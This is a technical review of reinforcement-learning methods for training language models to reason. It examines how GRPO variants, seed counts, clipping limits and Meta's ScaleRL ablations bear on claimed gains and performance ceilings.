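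He and colleagues say their recipe used half the compute of its rivals, but this is a rough estimate. They multiplied the number of rollouts by the maximum context length, which gave about 140 billion tokens for their R1-Distill run and 280 billion for ProRL-V2. For ProRL-V2, they assumed that dynamic sampling discarded half of the rollouts. Without that assumption its total is also 140 billion, and they accept that the two runs would then have used comparable compute. They also counted every answer at the maximum length, although their own model's answers averaged 4,000 to 5,000 tokens for most of the run. A safer conclusion is that the simple recipe matched the elaborate ones with similar or less compute.

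Their two ablations are more informative about individual tweaks. In the first, they added DAPO's soft penalty for answers that come within 4,000 tokens of the limit. The score on AIME 2024 levelled off at 50%, compared with 55% without the penalty. Output entropy fell to 0.5–0.6, less than half its usual level, which suggests the penalty made the model settle on short answers before it had tried enough alternatives. In *DAPO*, the same kind of penalty had added three points.

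The second ablation kept the penalty and replaced the answer checker with a more lenient one. The original checker requires precise formatting and marks some correct answers wrong. The replacement makes fewer of these mistakes, so it should have given a cleaner signal, but the score levelled off at 45%. He and colleagues suggest that the strict checker gives more varied feedback, or that having to format answers precisely makes the model compute more carefully. They tested neither idea and never tried the lenient checker without the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown. Each version had only one run. Five points on AIME is one and a half problems, though the large drop in entropy makes it unlikely that scoring noise alone explains the penalty's effect.

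Clipping may be unnecessary in some small runs. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed both clipping and the importance ratio from GRPO. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school-level problems. Average scores on English mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.1 points. Differences that small could be due to chance, but there was no sign that removing clipping did harm.

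When rollouts are fresh, however, there is nothing to clip and the two algorithms have the same gradient. Carrino and colleagues also capped answers at 512 tokens, so their result is weak evidence about long reasoning runs. Their other ablation, ignoring below-average rollouts, had a clearer effect on the smallest model, cutting its average from 25.6% to 17.0%, but it lowered the other two models' averages by less than two points.

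### A ranking that reversed with model size

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared a wider range of methods in about 240 runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the runs used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) or a related method. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. It generates no rollouts during training.

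Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. None of the variants significantly beat the original, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than the original, with a p-value of 0.013. That would normally count as significant, but with 19 comparisons Li required a p-value below 0.0026 to guard against false positives.

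Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains, but the experiment was too small to show this. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, but scores typically varied by about two points between runs, so the gap between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. A gap would have to be roughly five or six points to pass the corrected significance threshold, so the test would miss most gains of the size that tweak papers report.

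The training software also failed to pass the seeds to the component that orders the data, and 12 of the 20 versions ended with identical training losses in all five runs. After fixing this, Li retrained some methods with three seeds each. A variant called IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. The sample is small, but the result counts against the claim that no variant improves on DPO.

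The ranking of methods reversed at 7 billion parameters. The table shows scores on GSM8K, which also supplied the training data. Strict scoring requires the answer in the prescribed format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
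| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's rise from last place to first depends on the scoring rule. With flexible scoring, it ranks fourth of five at 7B, and the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to 4.7. Part of the reversal remains, with SFT still falling from first to last and DPO rising from fourth to first. But each 7B score effectively comes from a single run, because the seed fault made the repeats identical.

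The reversal also isn't direct evidence about GRPO tweaks, because Li ran no online methods (those that generate new rollouts during training) above 1.5 billion parameters. At 1.5B, a token-level version of GRPO had the best score of any method at 58.0%, while GSPO reached 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. Li's CISPO runs clipped 73–85% of tokens and produced invalid numerical values. MiniMax designed CISPO to keep every token, so a faulty implementation is a more likely explanation than a bad method.

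Even the large differences at 1.5B were mostly confined to the training task. Five methods that differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K differed by at most 0.5 points on the harder MATH benchmark. Li's whole project took about 235 GPU-hours, including evaluation, or around one hour per run. A single JustRL run used nearly fifty times that total.

### What more seeds do to a ranking

The largest multi-seed comparison of 2026, *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues), tested tweaks that choose or reweight training data. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics, logic and science problems in 13 configurations, with 12 seeds each. Plain GRPO raised the average over 12 benchmarks by 7.8 points. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting rollouts clearly improved on plain GRPO, and none of the three methods for adjusting the mix of subjects clearly improved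 on a fixed mix.

The best of the eight was a stricter variant of DAPO's filter, which scored 0.08 points higher than plain GRPO. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.67 to 0.82, so a gain of more than about one point is unlikely in this setup. The result does not carry over directly to DAPO's dynamic sampling. With five rollouts per prompt, this filter kept only prompts that the model solved two or three times, so it discarded some that DAPO would have used. Unlike DAPO, it also did not refill the batch.

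With only three of their 12 seeds, Liang and colleagues would have picked a different winner. A method that kept the half of the rollouts with the largest advantages came first among the selection methods on those three seeds, but scored 0.4 points below plain GRPO over all 12.

The ranking of tweaks also depended on the choice of benchmarks. For an instruction-tuned model, the ranking on six mostly mathematical benchmarks had a correlation of −0.33 with the ranking on all 12, which included logic. Most papers on tweaks test only mathematics, so their winners could change if the same trained models were tested on other benchmarks.

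Liang and colleagues also tested some methods at other model sizes, using three seeds. The DAPO-like filter scored 0.8 points below plain GRPO at both 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, matched it at 7 billion, and scored 1.2 points above it at 14 billion. The filter may become useful as models grow, but the pattern could also be noise. With three seeds, the standard error on each difference is roughly 0.7 points if the variation is similar to that at 7 billion parameters.

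How many seeds a comparison needs depends on how much the runs vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses a standard formula that comes to

seeds per method ≈ 16 × (spread between seeds / true gain)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, a five-point gain needs 16 seeds per method and a two-point gain about 99. If the standard deviation is only half a point, a few seeds are plenty for a two-point gain. Three seeds can therefore be convincing in one setup and nearly worthless in another.

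*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports a misleading gain from a single run with small models that operate websites. The best GRPO configuration beat the starting model by 5.1 points in that run, but when repeated with six seeds it averaged 49.7%, against 49.1% for the starting model.

Repeating an experiment with other seeds can also show which part of a reported gain is reliable. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) proposes Cue-GRPO, which gives more credit to unusual correct solutions. In the main experiment, it beat GRPO by 1.0 point on single attempts at AIME problems, but with two other seeds it trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points. In all three runs, it led by 2.3 to 4.4 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The tweak seems to make the model's attempts more varied without making a typical attempt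 better.

### Gains that survive repetition

Other tweaks do keep their lead across several seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that VEPO, which rewards a measure of variety in the model's outputs, beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.4 points in each of three paired runs at 1.5 billion parameters and again at 7 billion. Results differed by only about half a point between seeds. In *SAEPO* (2026), a method that uses the model's internal features to decide which tokens get credit beat GRPO by an average of 3.3 points over three seeds at 1.7 billion parameters. Adaptive clipping had a smaller effect in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026). It beat GRPO by 0.1 to 1.7 points, and the gains were significant on three of six benchmarks.

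Repeating runs with different seeds does not correct a weak baseline. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the largest of these gains, 5.6 to 9.6 points over five seeds on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 71.8% on GSM8K after GRPO and 77.4% with the new method, AVSPO. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 base model half that size scored 91.4% after plain GRPO. The training and test setups differ, but the larger model's baseline was about 20 points lower, which suggests that better settings might have raised its score more than AVSPO did.

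All of these gains were reported by the teams that proposed the methods, who had the most reason to tune them. Tweaks often do less well when another team runs them as baselines. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), three existing methods for keeping a model's outputs varied never beat plain GRPO by more than about 0.4 points on average, and most scored below it. Competing teams may tune such baselines too little, so the real gains are probably between what the two kinds of team report.

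Dr. GRPO is an exception that did well when another paper used it as a baseline. In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), it scored 81.6% on MATH-500 against 75.5% for GRPO, averaged over three seeds of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a spread of less than half a point. The audit of Oat-Zero lacked this matched comparison. Dr. GRPO also led by 3.9 points on OlympiadBench, but by only 0.7 on AIME 2024, which is within the noise. The 6.1-point gain on MATH-500 is the largest of the three but the least trustworthy, because this model reproduces many MATH-500 problems from memory.

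The strongest opposing case comes from a tweak that changes what the model trains on. GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem if every rollout fails. AdaPrefix-GRPO, introduced in *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026), gives the model the opening of a correct solution to complete. It adjusts the length of these openings every ten steps to keep the success rate near 50%, where the learning signal is largest. Harder problems get longer openings. The openings shrink to nothing towards the end of training, and every test uses problems without them.

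Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard problems and gave each method the same number of arithmetic operations. The scores below are averages over three seeds.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 | Held-out hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 63.7 | 10.1 | 30.1 |
| PrefixRL (openings of fixed length) | 65.4 | 13.7 | 36.2 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 70.1 | 17.2 | 48.2 |

On the held-out problems, the method gained 18 points over GRPO, while seeds differed by less than 1.2 points. Because the model writes only the rest of each solution, it made about 2.1 passes over the data in the time GRPO took to make one. This extra speed does not explain the gain, because plain GRPO remained far behind in a single-seed test that gave it the same number of steps and about twice the compute.

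Beliaev's compute budget excludes the step of measuring each problem's difficulty beforehand. Based on the published settings, that step takes about 39,000 rollouts, compared with 57,000 in the entire GRPO run. But these rollouts involve no training updates, which account for three-quarters of the compute used by an ordinary rollout. If answers are of similar length, the omitted compute is about a sixth of the budget, too little to explain the difference.

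More importantly, AdaPrefix-GRPO uses worked solutions and plain GRPO does not, so the two methods differ in training data as well as in algorithm. PrefixRL used the same solutions and gained only six points, so most of the improvement seems to come from adjusting the openings during training. Beliaev has not released the training code, which makes the result harder to check.

### From short runs to long ones

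One clear reversal in a small study refutes the claim that a tweak helps in every setting. If token-level loss helps a base model and hurts its aligned version in the same codebase, a developer has to test it on the model they plan to train. The large number of such reversals is good evidence that a tweak's effect depends on the setting, even though some of the individual results from single-seed studies are probably wrong.

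Short runs can miss effects that appear late. In the *JustRL* ablations, the runs separated only after about 2,000 steps. The configuration in *Tricks or Traps?* stops at 500 steps, and Liang and colleagues mostly trained for 300. Runs of either length would have ended long before the length penalty did visible damage. More seeds would not have revealed the damage, because every repeat would have stopped too early.

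The AdaPrefix-GRPO comparison is shorter still. Plain GRPO ran for about 112 steps, and the total compute budget for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a modern chip could in principle perform in a few hours. The tweak might raise the best performance the model can reach, since it produced solutions to problems that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. It might also just reach the same level sooner than plain GRPO. Finding out would require a plain GRPO run of several thousand steps.

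The method's lead on the held-out problems shrank from 22 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 18 at 1.7 billion and 9 at 4 billion. This may not mean that the gain fades with scale, because every model trained on the same problems. Plain GRPO already brought the largest model to 55%, and a bigger model had fewer problems it couldn't solve that the tweak could help with. Harder problems might restore the lead.

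## Meta's ablation study of 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues tested many of the same tweaks with far more compute. Their study used over 400,000 GPU-hours, about 35 times as many as a JustRL run and 1,700 times as many as Li's whole project. With that budget, they could track a tweak's effect over thousands of training steps and test it both by adding it to a plain baseline and by removing it from a finished recipe. Several tweaks greatly improved the baseline, but removing any one of them from the finished recipe hardly changed the level the model's performance was approaching.

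### The model, the data and the stages

Most experiments used a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning, after removing trivial prompts and any overlap with AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. For reinforcement learning they used Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer scored +1 and a wrong one −1. The model had about 12,000 tokens for reasoning and 2,000 for writing the solution.

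Meta's researchers held out 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 steps, sampling 16 answers to each. With 16,000 answers per measurement, resampling adds at most 0.4 points of noise, though results can still vary between training runs. The held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems, so a higher pass rate on them may not carry over to other tests. The study reports AIME scores for changes in batch size, answer length, model size and task mix, but not for the individual tweaks.

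Each run used 80 Nvidia chips, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. One pass over the problems took about 1,000 steps, or 1,500 GPU-hours.

The experiments began with forward ablations, which add one change to a plain baseline and measure the effect. These ran for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about two days, because some versions became unstable beyond that point. At roughly 2,500 steps, they were still several times longer than most runs in the small comparisons. Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL. Next, they ran leave-one-out ablations, in which they changed one part of ScaleRL back to its baseline setting and trained again for 16,000 GPU-hours, or a little over eight days. They also did a few larger runs, the longest of 100,000 GPU-hours, to test whether the fitted curves could forecast progress.

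The longer a run, the less its estimated ceiling depends on extrapolation. On the curve fitted to ScaleRL, the model reaches about 70% of its total gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000. The leave-one-out runs therefore came close to their ceilings, while the ceilings for the shorter forward ablations are extrapolations from curves that were still rising.

### Adding one change to the baseline

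The baseline was GRPO without the KL penalty, but with clip-higher and forced interruption, which limits answer length. It averaged the loss by sample and divided advantages by each prompt's standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues first chose a schedule for generating rollouts, added it to the baseline, then tested the other changes one at a time.

| Choice | Options | Result in the forward ablation |
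|---|---|---|
| Rollout schedule | PipelineRL or alternating rounds | Similar ceilings, PipelineRL much more efficient |
| Loss | CISPO, GSPO or DAPO | Much higher ceiling with CISPO or GSPO |
| Output layer | 32-bit or lower precision | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 with 32-bit |
| Loss averaging | By prompt, by sample or over all tokens | Highest ceiling when averaging by prompt |
| Advantage normalization | By prompt, by batch or none | Almost no difference |
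| Prompts with identical rewards | Filter out or keep | Higher ceiling with filtering |
| Prompts solved at least 90% of the time | Remove for good or keep | Higher ceiling with removal |

The two largest effects came from tweaks that MiniMax had already adopted for M1. CISPO's pass rate kept rising almost linearly for longer than the others' did, and it finished slightly ahead of GSPO. The 32-bit output layer raised the projected ceiling by nine points but did not improve efficiency, whereas most of the winning options improved both.

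The study measured that nine-point gain without any other correction for the mismatch between the generation and training software, as Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. One such correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the generator's, up to a cap. A developer who already uses a correction like this may gain much less from extra precision.

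The normalization results bear on the dispute over Dr. GRPO's second change. At this scale, dividing advantages by the prompt's standard deviation, by the batch's or by neither made no clear difference. Khatri and colleagues chose batch-level normalization because it was marginally ahead and they considered it theoretically sound. In *Tricks or Traps?*, dividing by the standard deviation did harm mainly on easy problems. Polaris may contain too few problems that are easy for the 8-billion-parameter model to show that harm.

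The table doesn't include dynamic sampling, the tweak with the largest gain in *DAPO*. Khatri and colleagues didn't test it directly, reasoning that refilling the batch works much like using a larger one. They did test zero-variance filtering, which does half of what dynamic sampling does.

The rollout schedule shows how a result can depend on the unit of compute. Usually, generation and training alternate, with up to eight updates per batch, so rollouts grow stale and chips sit idle until the longest answers finish. PipelineRL keeps the generators running continuously and sends them new parameters after every update, even mid-answer, so one answer can contain tokens from several versions of the model. The trainer pauses if it gets eight updates ahead.

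Khatri and colleagues report that PipelineRL mainly increases B, the steepness of the curve, and attribute this to reduced idle time. This explanation is incomplete because compute appears in the formula only as the ratio C_mid/C. If every step took half as many GPU-hours, the midpoint would halve and B would stay the same. A higher B requires a benefit that grows during the run. Perhaps idle time increases as answers get longer, or training on fresher rollouts helps more in later stages.

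The saving also depends on how much time the chips previously spent idle. Interconnects reports that continuous generation and mid-answer updates increase throughput more than fourfold over standard implementations. But GPU-hours include idle time, and Wolfe notes that the same training can take very different amounts of time in different software. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the same kind of curve but counts arithmetic operations instead of GPU-hours, to isolate the compute that the algorithm itself needs. An idle chip performs no operations, so any part of PipelineRL's advantage that comes from less waiting would disappear under that count, though a developer would still save money.

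### Removing one change from the full recipe

ScaleRL combines eight choices that existed before the study: PipelineRL, forced interruption, the CISPO loss, averaging by prompt, batch-level normalization, a 32-bit output layer, zero-variance filtering and no-positive-resampling. The fitted ceiling for the full recipe is 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues describe seven leave-one-out variants of ScaleRL. One removes the 32-bit output layer, and others restore DAPO's loss, sample averaging, prompt-level normalization, alternating rounds or the prompts with identical rewards. The ceilings of all seven lie within 0.02 of each other, the margin of error estimated from three repeats of ScaleRL. The 32-bit output layer had added nine points to the baseline, but when it was removed from ScaleRL, any drop was within that margin.

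The seventh variant replaces forced interruption with DAPO's soft length penalty. For this shorter limit, the penalty starts at 12,000 tokens, reaches a full point at 14,000 and applies only to correct answers. It brought no improvement, and its measured effect was close to zero. The same kind of penalty had raised scores by three points in the *DAPO* recipe and lowered them by five in the *JustRL* recipe.

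The remaining differences are in efficiency, which Khatri and colleagues compared by fixing the ceiling at the average of all the runs and refitting the other parameters. ScaleRL with CISPO then had a B of 2.01, and the version with DAPO's loss had 1.77. If both runs had the same midpoint, the one with DAPO's loss would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the total gain and 22% more to reach 95%. Avoiding that extra compute would be worthwhile in a run that costs millions of dollars, but it is a much smaller benefit than a higher ceiling would be.

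The difference in B is also less certain than two decimal places would imply. Because every run was fitted with the same ceiling, any small difference in the true ceilings would appear as a difference in steepness or midpoint. Khatri and colleagues say that the error margin for B is hard to estimate, and their fits to a single long run gave values from 1.56 to 1.70, depending on which part of the run they included. The gap of 0.24 is not much larger than that spread of 0.14. Across the whole set, ScaleRL slightly outperformed its variants in either ceiling or efficiency, which suggests that the components help a little, but the evidence for any one of them is weak.

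### Why the two tests disagree

The main explanation is that tweaks overlap. Suppose a fault lowers the baseline's score by nine points, and either of two tweaks can remove it. Adding either tweak to the baseline raises the score by nine points, and so does adding both. Summing their separate gains would give 18 points, which is too high. Leave-one-out tests would put each tweak's gain at zero, because when one is removed, the other still fixes the fault.

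A recipe that has either CISPO or the 32-bit output layer probably needs the other less, because both limit the damage from importance ratios distorted by the mismatch between generator and trainer. If the generator gives a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer gives it 0.013, the ratio is 1.3. Under DAPO's loss with an upper limit of 1.26, that token has no effect in a correct rollout. Extra precision brings the two probabilities closer together, while CISPO keeps the token and gives it a weight of 1.3.

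The fitted ceilings support this account. Using a 32-bit output layer alone raised the baseline's projected ceiling to 0.61, the same as the full ScaleRL recipe's. CISPO, filtering, averaging by prompt and the curriculum rule each raised the baseline's ceiling too, so adding up the separate gains would have greatly overestimated the ceiling of the full recipe.

But the baseline with 32-bit precision was worse than ScaleRL in practice, because it could not train for as long. The table shows roughly how long Khatri and colleagues could train each version.

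| Version | Approximate GPU-hours before training became unreliable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,500 |
| Baseline with DAPO's upper clipping limit at ε = 0.26 | 5,000 |
| Baseline with 32-bit output layer | 6,000 |
| Baseline with CISPO | 7,000 |
| ScaleRL | Stable at 16,000, and at 100,000 with larger batches |

Stability also explains part of the disagreement. A run that is close to breaking down often flattens early, and a curve fitted to it will show a low ceiling. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that their less stable setups often levelled off early or departed from the expected shape. The baseline's 0.52 may therefore partly reflect how soon training went wrong. A tweak that postpones the breakdown will seem to raise the ceiling, even if it would not improve a stable run.

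Khatri and colleagues observed that breakdowns followed a rise in truncation, the share of answers that still ran past the length limit despite the interruption. When truncation reached 10–15%, performance usually fell and did not recover by itself. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ScaleRL kept it below 5% for over 90% of training. They attribute the damage to having fewer usable rollouts. But losing 15% of a batch of 768 is a modest reduction that still leaves about 650, so truncation may be more a symptom than a cause, though it is a useful warning sign either way.

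Some of the forward gains may also be luck. The study describes repeated runs only for ScaleRL. For the other comparisons, choosing the option with the highest projected ceiling tends to favour runs that happened to go well, so their advantage should shrink in a second experiment. Liang and colleagues saw this when the winner over three seeds fell behind plain GRPO over 12. Chance could plausibly explain small gains, such as those from loss averaging, but it is unlikely to explain a nine-point gain.

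Each leave-one-out variant keeps seven of ScaleRL's eight components, so the ablations can't show what would happen if two were removed. If CISPO and 32-bit precision each compensate for the other's absence, removing both should lower the ceiling much more than removing either one. Testing every pair once would take 28 runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, or 448,000 GPU-hours, which is more than the entire study used. Testing only the pairs that seem likely to overlap would take much less compute and would show directly how much of each gain is shared.

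### Sensitivity to DAPO's clipping limit

The loss comparison depends partly on how well each loss was tuned. Khatri and colleagues found that the projected ceiling under DAPO's loss rises with the upper clipping limit, ε, up to a point and then falls. The peak is narrow, with a ceiling of 0.530 at ε = 0.26 and 0.480 at ε = 0.27 in their plot. They conclude that this limit changes the ceiling, whereas most such settings change only the speed of training.

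A five-point drop is hard to explain by the change in clipping alone. For a token with an old probability of 0.01, moving ε from 0.26 to 0.27 raises the limit from 0.0126 to 0.0127. The difference could build up over thousands of steps, but chance could also explain the drop. The 0.02 margin comes from ScaleRL, which is unusually stable, and an unstable setup probably varies more from run to run. If two nearly identical baselines can differ by five points, a nine-point gain over a single baseline is less certain. A few repeats of the baseline would have shown whether the peak is real.

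Either explanation counts against DAPO's loss. If the peak is real, a developer has to find it again for each new model. *Tricks or Traps?* found that the best limit differed even between two sizes of Qwen3. If the peak is noise, the loss gives unpredictable results. By contrast, CISPO showed no significant difference between caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO also tolerated small changes to its range, but only when the range was the right order of magnitude. The range Zheng and colleagues had used worked worse in Meta's study than one about ten times as wide.

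A team that copied GSPO's published settings into this codebase would have underestimated the method, much as Li probably underestimated CISPO because of a faulty implementation. Meta's researchers eventually chose CISPO over GSPO, partly because some GSPO runs diverged.

### The case for keeping redundant parts

Khatri and colleagues argue against leaving out a component just because removing it has little effect. They say a component that seems redundant in one recipe can provide stability that becomes decisive in another, and they give two examples.

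The first is 32-bit precision. The researchers repeated the leave-one-out test on Llama-4 Scout, a Meta mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters and 16 experts. ScaleRL did better with the 32-bit output layer than without it, unlike on the dense model. This is good evidence that a tweak can be redundant in one model and useful in a larger one, so the dense model's results can't be used as a general guide to which tweaks are safe to remove. The Scout comparison is a single pair of runs, but it fits MiniMax's experience that the mismatch did not appear in its smaller dense models.

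DAPO's loss reaches a ceiling similar to CISPO's inside ScaleRL, but it needs careful tuning, and CISPO does not. A large run may be too expensive to repeat with a different clipping limit, so a loss that works across a wide range of settings is useful in a way the final score doesn't measure. For a developer who can't repeat a run, a method's average result without tuning may be a better guide than its best result with tuning.

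The argument is weaker for the remaining components. Khatri and colleagues offer no comparable evidence that batch-level normalization or averaging by prompt protects larger models, and a developer could justify keeping any tweak by saying it might help elsewhere. Zero-variance filtering adds almost no overhead, which is reason enough to keep it. A tweak that needs extra rollouts or another model would need a demonstrated benefit in the setting where the developer plans to use it.

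### Comparing whole recipes

Khatri and colleagues also used their own model and data to compare ScaleRL with versions of four published recipes, including the one for Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

| Recipe | Loss | Averaging | Rollout schedule | 32-bit output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | GRPO, ε = 0.2 on both sides | By sample | Alternating rounds | No |
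| DAPO | DAPO, upper ε = 0.26 | By prompt | Alternating rounds | No |
| Magistral | Similar to DAPO | By prompt | PipelineRL | No |
| MiniMax | CISPO | By prompt | Alternating rounds | Yes |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | By prompt | PipelineRL | Yes |

ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues trained the recipes for longer, ScaleRL and MiniMax stayed close to the curves fitted to their earlier progress. Based on this comparison, the researchers also warn that a method that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a large one, as in the earlier worked example. For the less stable recipes, however, the later part of the curve projects progress that the run could not sustain.

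The GRPO run broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours as truncation rose, so its fitted ceiling assumes a smooth continuation that did not happen. The result shows that this version of GRPO was unsuitable for a long run on this model, but not that the algorithm can never do better. *JustRL* trained a smaller model steadily for about 11,500 GPU-hours using GRPO with clip-higher, though on different chips and with different settings.

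Plain GRPO stayed stable for longer than the baseline for the forward ablations, even though that baseline included clip-higher and PipelineRL. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Part of the reason may be that PipelineRL fits more updates into each GPU-hour, so the baseline reached the same number of steps sooner. The baseline was not the most stable one available, and a more stable one would have left less instability for the tweaks to fix.

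Khatri and colleagues ran a modified version of DAPO. Its dynamic sampling was inefficient in their codebase because each generator received a fixed share of the prompts in advance, so a generator that drew many prompts whose rollouts all earned the same reward would have held up the others. They instead started with 1,280 rollouts and discarded those from such prompts, which still left more than the 768 that ScaleRL used. They argue that this gave DAPO an advantage, if anything. They describe it as the only change from the original, but they also set the upper clipping limit at 0.26 instead of 0.28. This probably helped DAPO too, since 0.26 was the best value they had found for its loss.

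ScaleRL had a different advantage, because Khatri and colleagues chose its components by their results on the same model, training data and held-out problems used in the comparison. Other teams had tuned the rival recipes for other models. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Lite PPO had the same advantage over DAPO. A fairer comparison would test all five recipes on a model that none of their designers had used.

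The comparison with MiniMax is the most informative. ScaleRL and MiniMax use the same loss, averaging method and output precision, and both discard prompts whose responses all receive the same reward. They differ mainly in rollout schedule, normalization, curriculum and batch size. In the leave-one-out runs, reverting the schedule or the normalization alone did not noticeably lower ScaleRL's ceiling, yet MiniMax, which has several of these differences at once, has a lower ceiling. Overlapping tweaks should produce this pattern, since a recipe can lose one of them with little effect but not several. Batch size may also have contributed, so the comparison doesn't prove that overlap explains the gap.

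### Which changes move the ceiling?

Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about which choices affect the performance ceiling. In the abstract, they list loss averaging, normalization, curriculum and the off-policy method as choices that mainly affect efficiency. But in their account of the forward ablations, averaging the loss by prompt gives the highest ceiling, and dropping solved prompts, a curriculum choice, also raises it.

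The paper's clearest inconsistency concerns the off-policy method, the choice between PipelineRL and alternating rounds. The main text gives the two similar ceilings. An appendix states that the choice affects the ceiling as well as the efficiency, which very few other choices do, and is therefore among the most consequential decisions in this kind of training. The appendix attributes this to PipelineRL's fresher rollouts, whereas the main text emphasizes idle time. The closing discussion lists the off-policy method, the loss and numerical precision as the three most important decisions.

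The conflict remained in the conference version, which Khatri and colleagues presented as a talk at ICLR 2026 with essentially the same abstract. Their slides list CISPO and 32-bit precision under "higher asymptote", and PipelineRL and the curriculum under efficiency.

That division combines results from two tests, and no single test in the study separates CISPO and 32-bit precision from all the other changes. On the unstable baseline, CISPO and 32-bit precision raised the ceiling, but so did averaging by prompt, filtering and the curriculum. In the leave-one-out runs, replacing PipelineRL with alternating rounds changed the ceiling by no more than the margin of error, which supports calling PipelineRL an efficiency gain. By that standard, CISPO and 32-bit precision are also efficiency gains on the dense model.

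According to the slides, longer training also cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling. This is true by definition, but it applies to the whole recipe, not to any single component. DAPO's loss had a low ceiling in the baseline but about the same ceiling as CISPO inside ScaleRL, so the loss alone did not set the limit. A developer with a disappointing run might do better to fix its numerical precision than to replace its algorithm.

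A published tweak's gain over plain GRPO is therefore a poor estimate of what it would add to a strong modern recipe, which may already contain another remedy for the same fault. Precision added nine points to the baseline, but at most about two to ScaleRL on the dense model. Leave-one-out results can understate a safeguard's value, because removing it has no effect when the recipe contains a substitute. A paper that reported both the gain over the baseline and the leave-one-out result would give developers a much better idea of what to expect.

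The particular results may not fully carry over to other settings, because the ablations rest almost entirely on one model and one collection of mathematics problems. Interconnects considers replication on different data essential. Its author's team at the research institute Ai2 has found that 8-billion-parameter models can solve most problems of this kind after simple fine-tuning on reasoning examples. A harder collection would contain more problems that the model never solves, so zero-variance filtering might matter more and the rule that removes solved prompts might matter less.

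## How well early training predicts the final ceiling

Every ceiling in the Meta study is an estimate from a fitted curve. If the first few thousand GPU-hours of a run were enough for a good estimate, developers could judge tweaks with a small fraction of the compute that full runs need. Khatri and colleagues propose using their curve this way. Their forecasts for stable recipes were accurate, but the main forecasts began after the runs had already achieved about nine-tenths of their total gain.

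### How the fit works

Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to regular measurements of the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems. They discard measurements from the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and almost linearly. They chose this cutoff because a later one left too few points and an earlier one included noise.

Khatri and colleagues use the remaining points to estimate the ceiling A, the steepness B and the midpoint C_mid. Fitting all three at once proved difficult, so they search a grid of every ceiling from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, each paired with 100 midpoints between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours. For each of these 7,100 pairs, a standard routine finds the B that brings the curve closest to the measurements. They keep the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors. Because of the grid's range, no run can receive a ceiling above 0.80, however fast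 it is still improving.

Studies of pre-training usually fit a power law instead, which here would be R(C) = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Khatri and colleagues fit both formulas to their longest run, whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

| Data used for the fit (GPU-hours) | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

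The power law found the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late data, such as the stretch from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

The two formulas are nearly the same late in a run, but they differ early on. Once C is much larger than C_mid, the S-curve reduces to a power law with D = (A − R0) × C_mid^B. With the values fitted to this run (C_mid of about 10,900 and B of 1.70), the S-curve puts the model at 21% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the matching power law puts it far below its starting point. A power law has to be much flatter to pass near the early measurements, and a flatter curve needs a higher ceiling. This is a good reason to prefer the S-curve to a power law for this run, but other curves could fit the same data.

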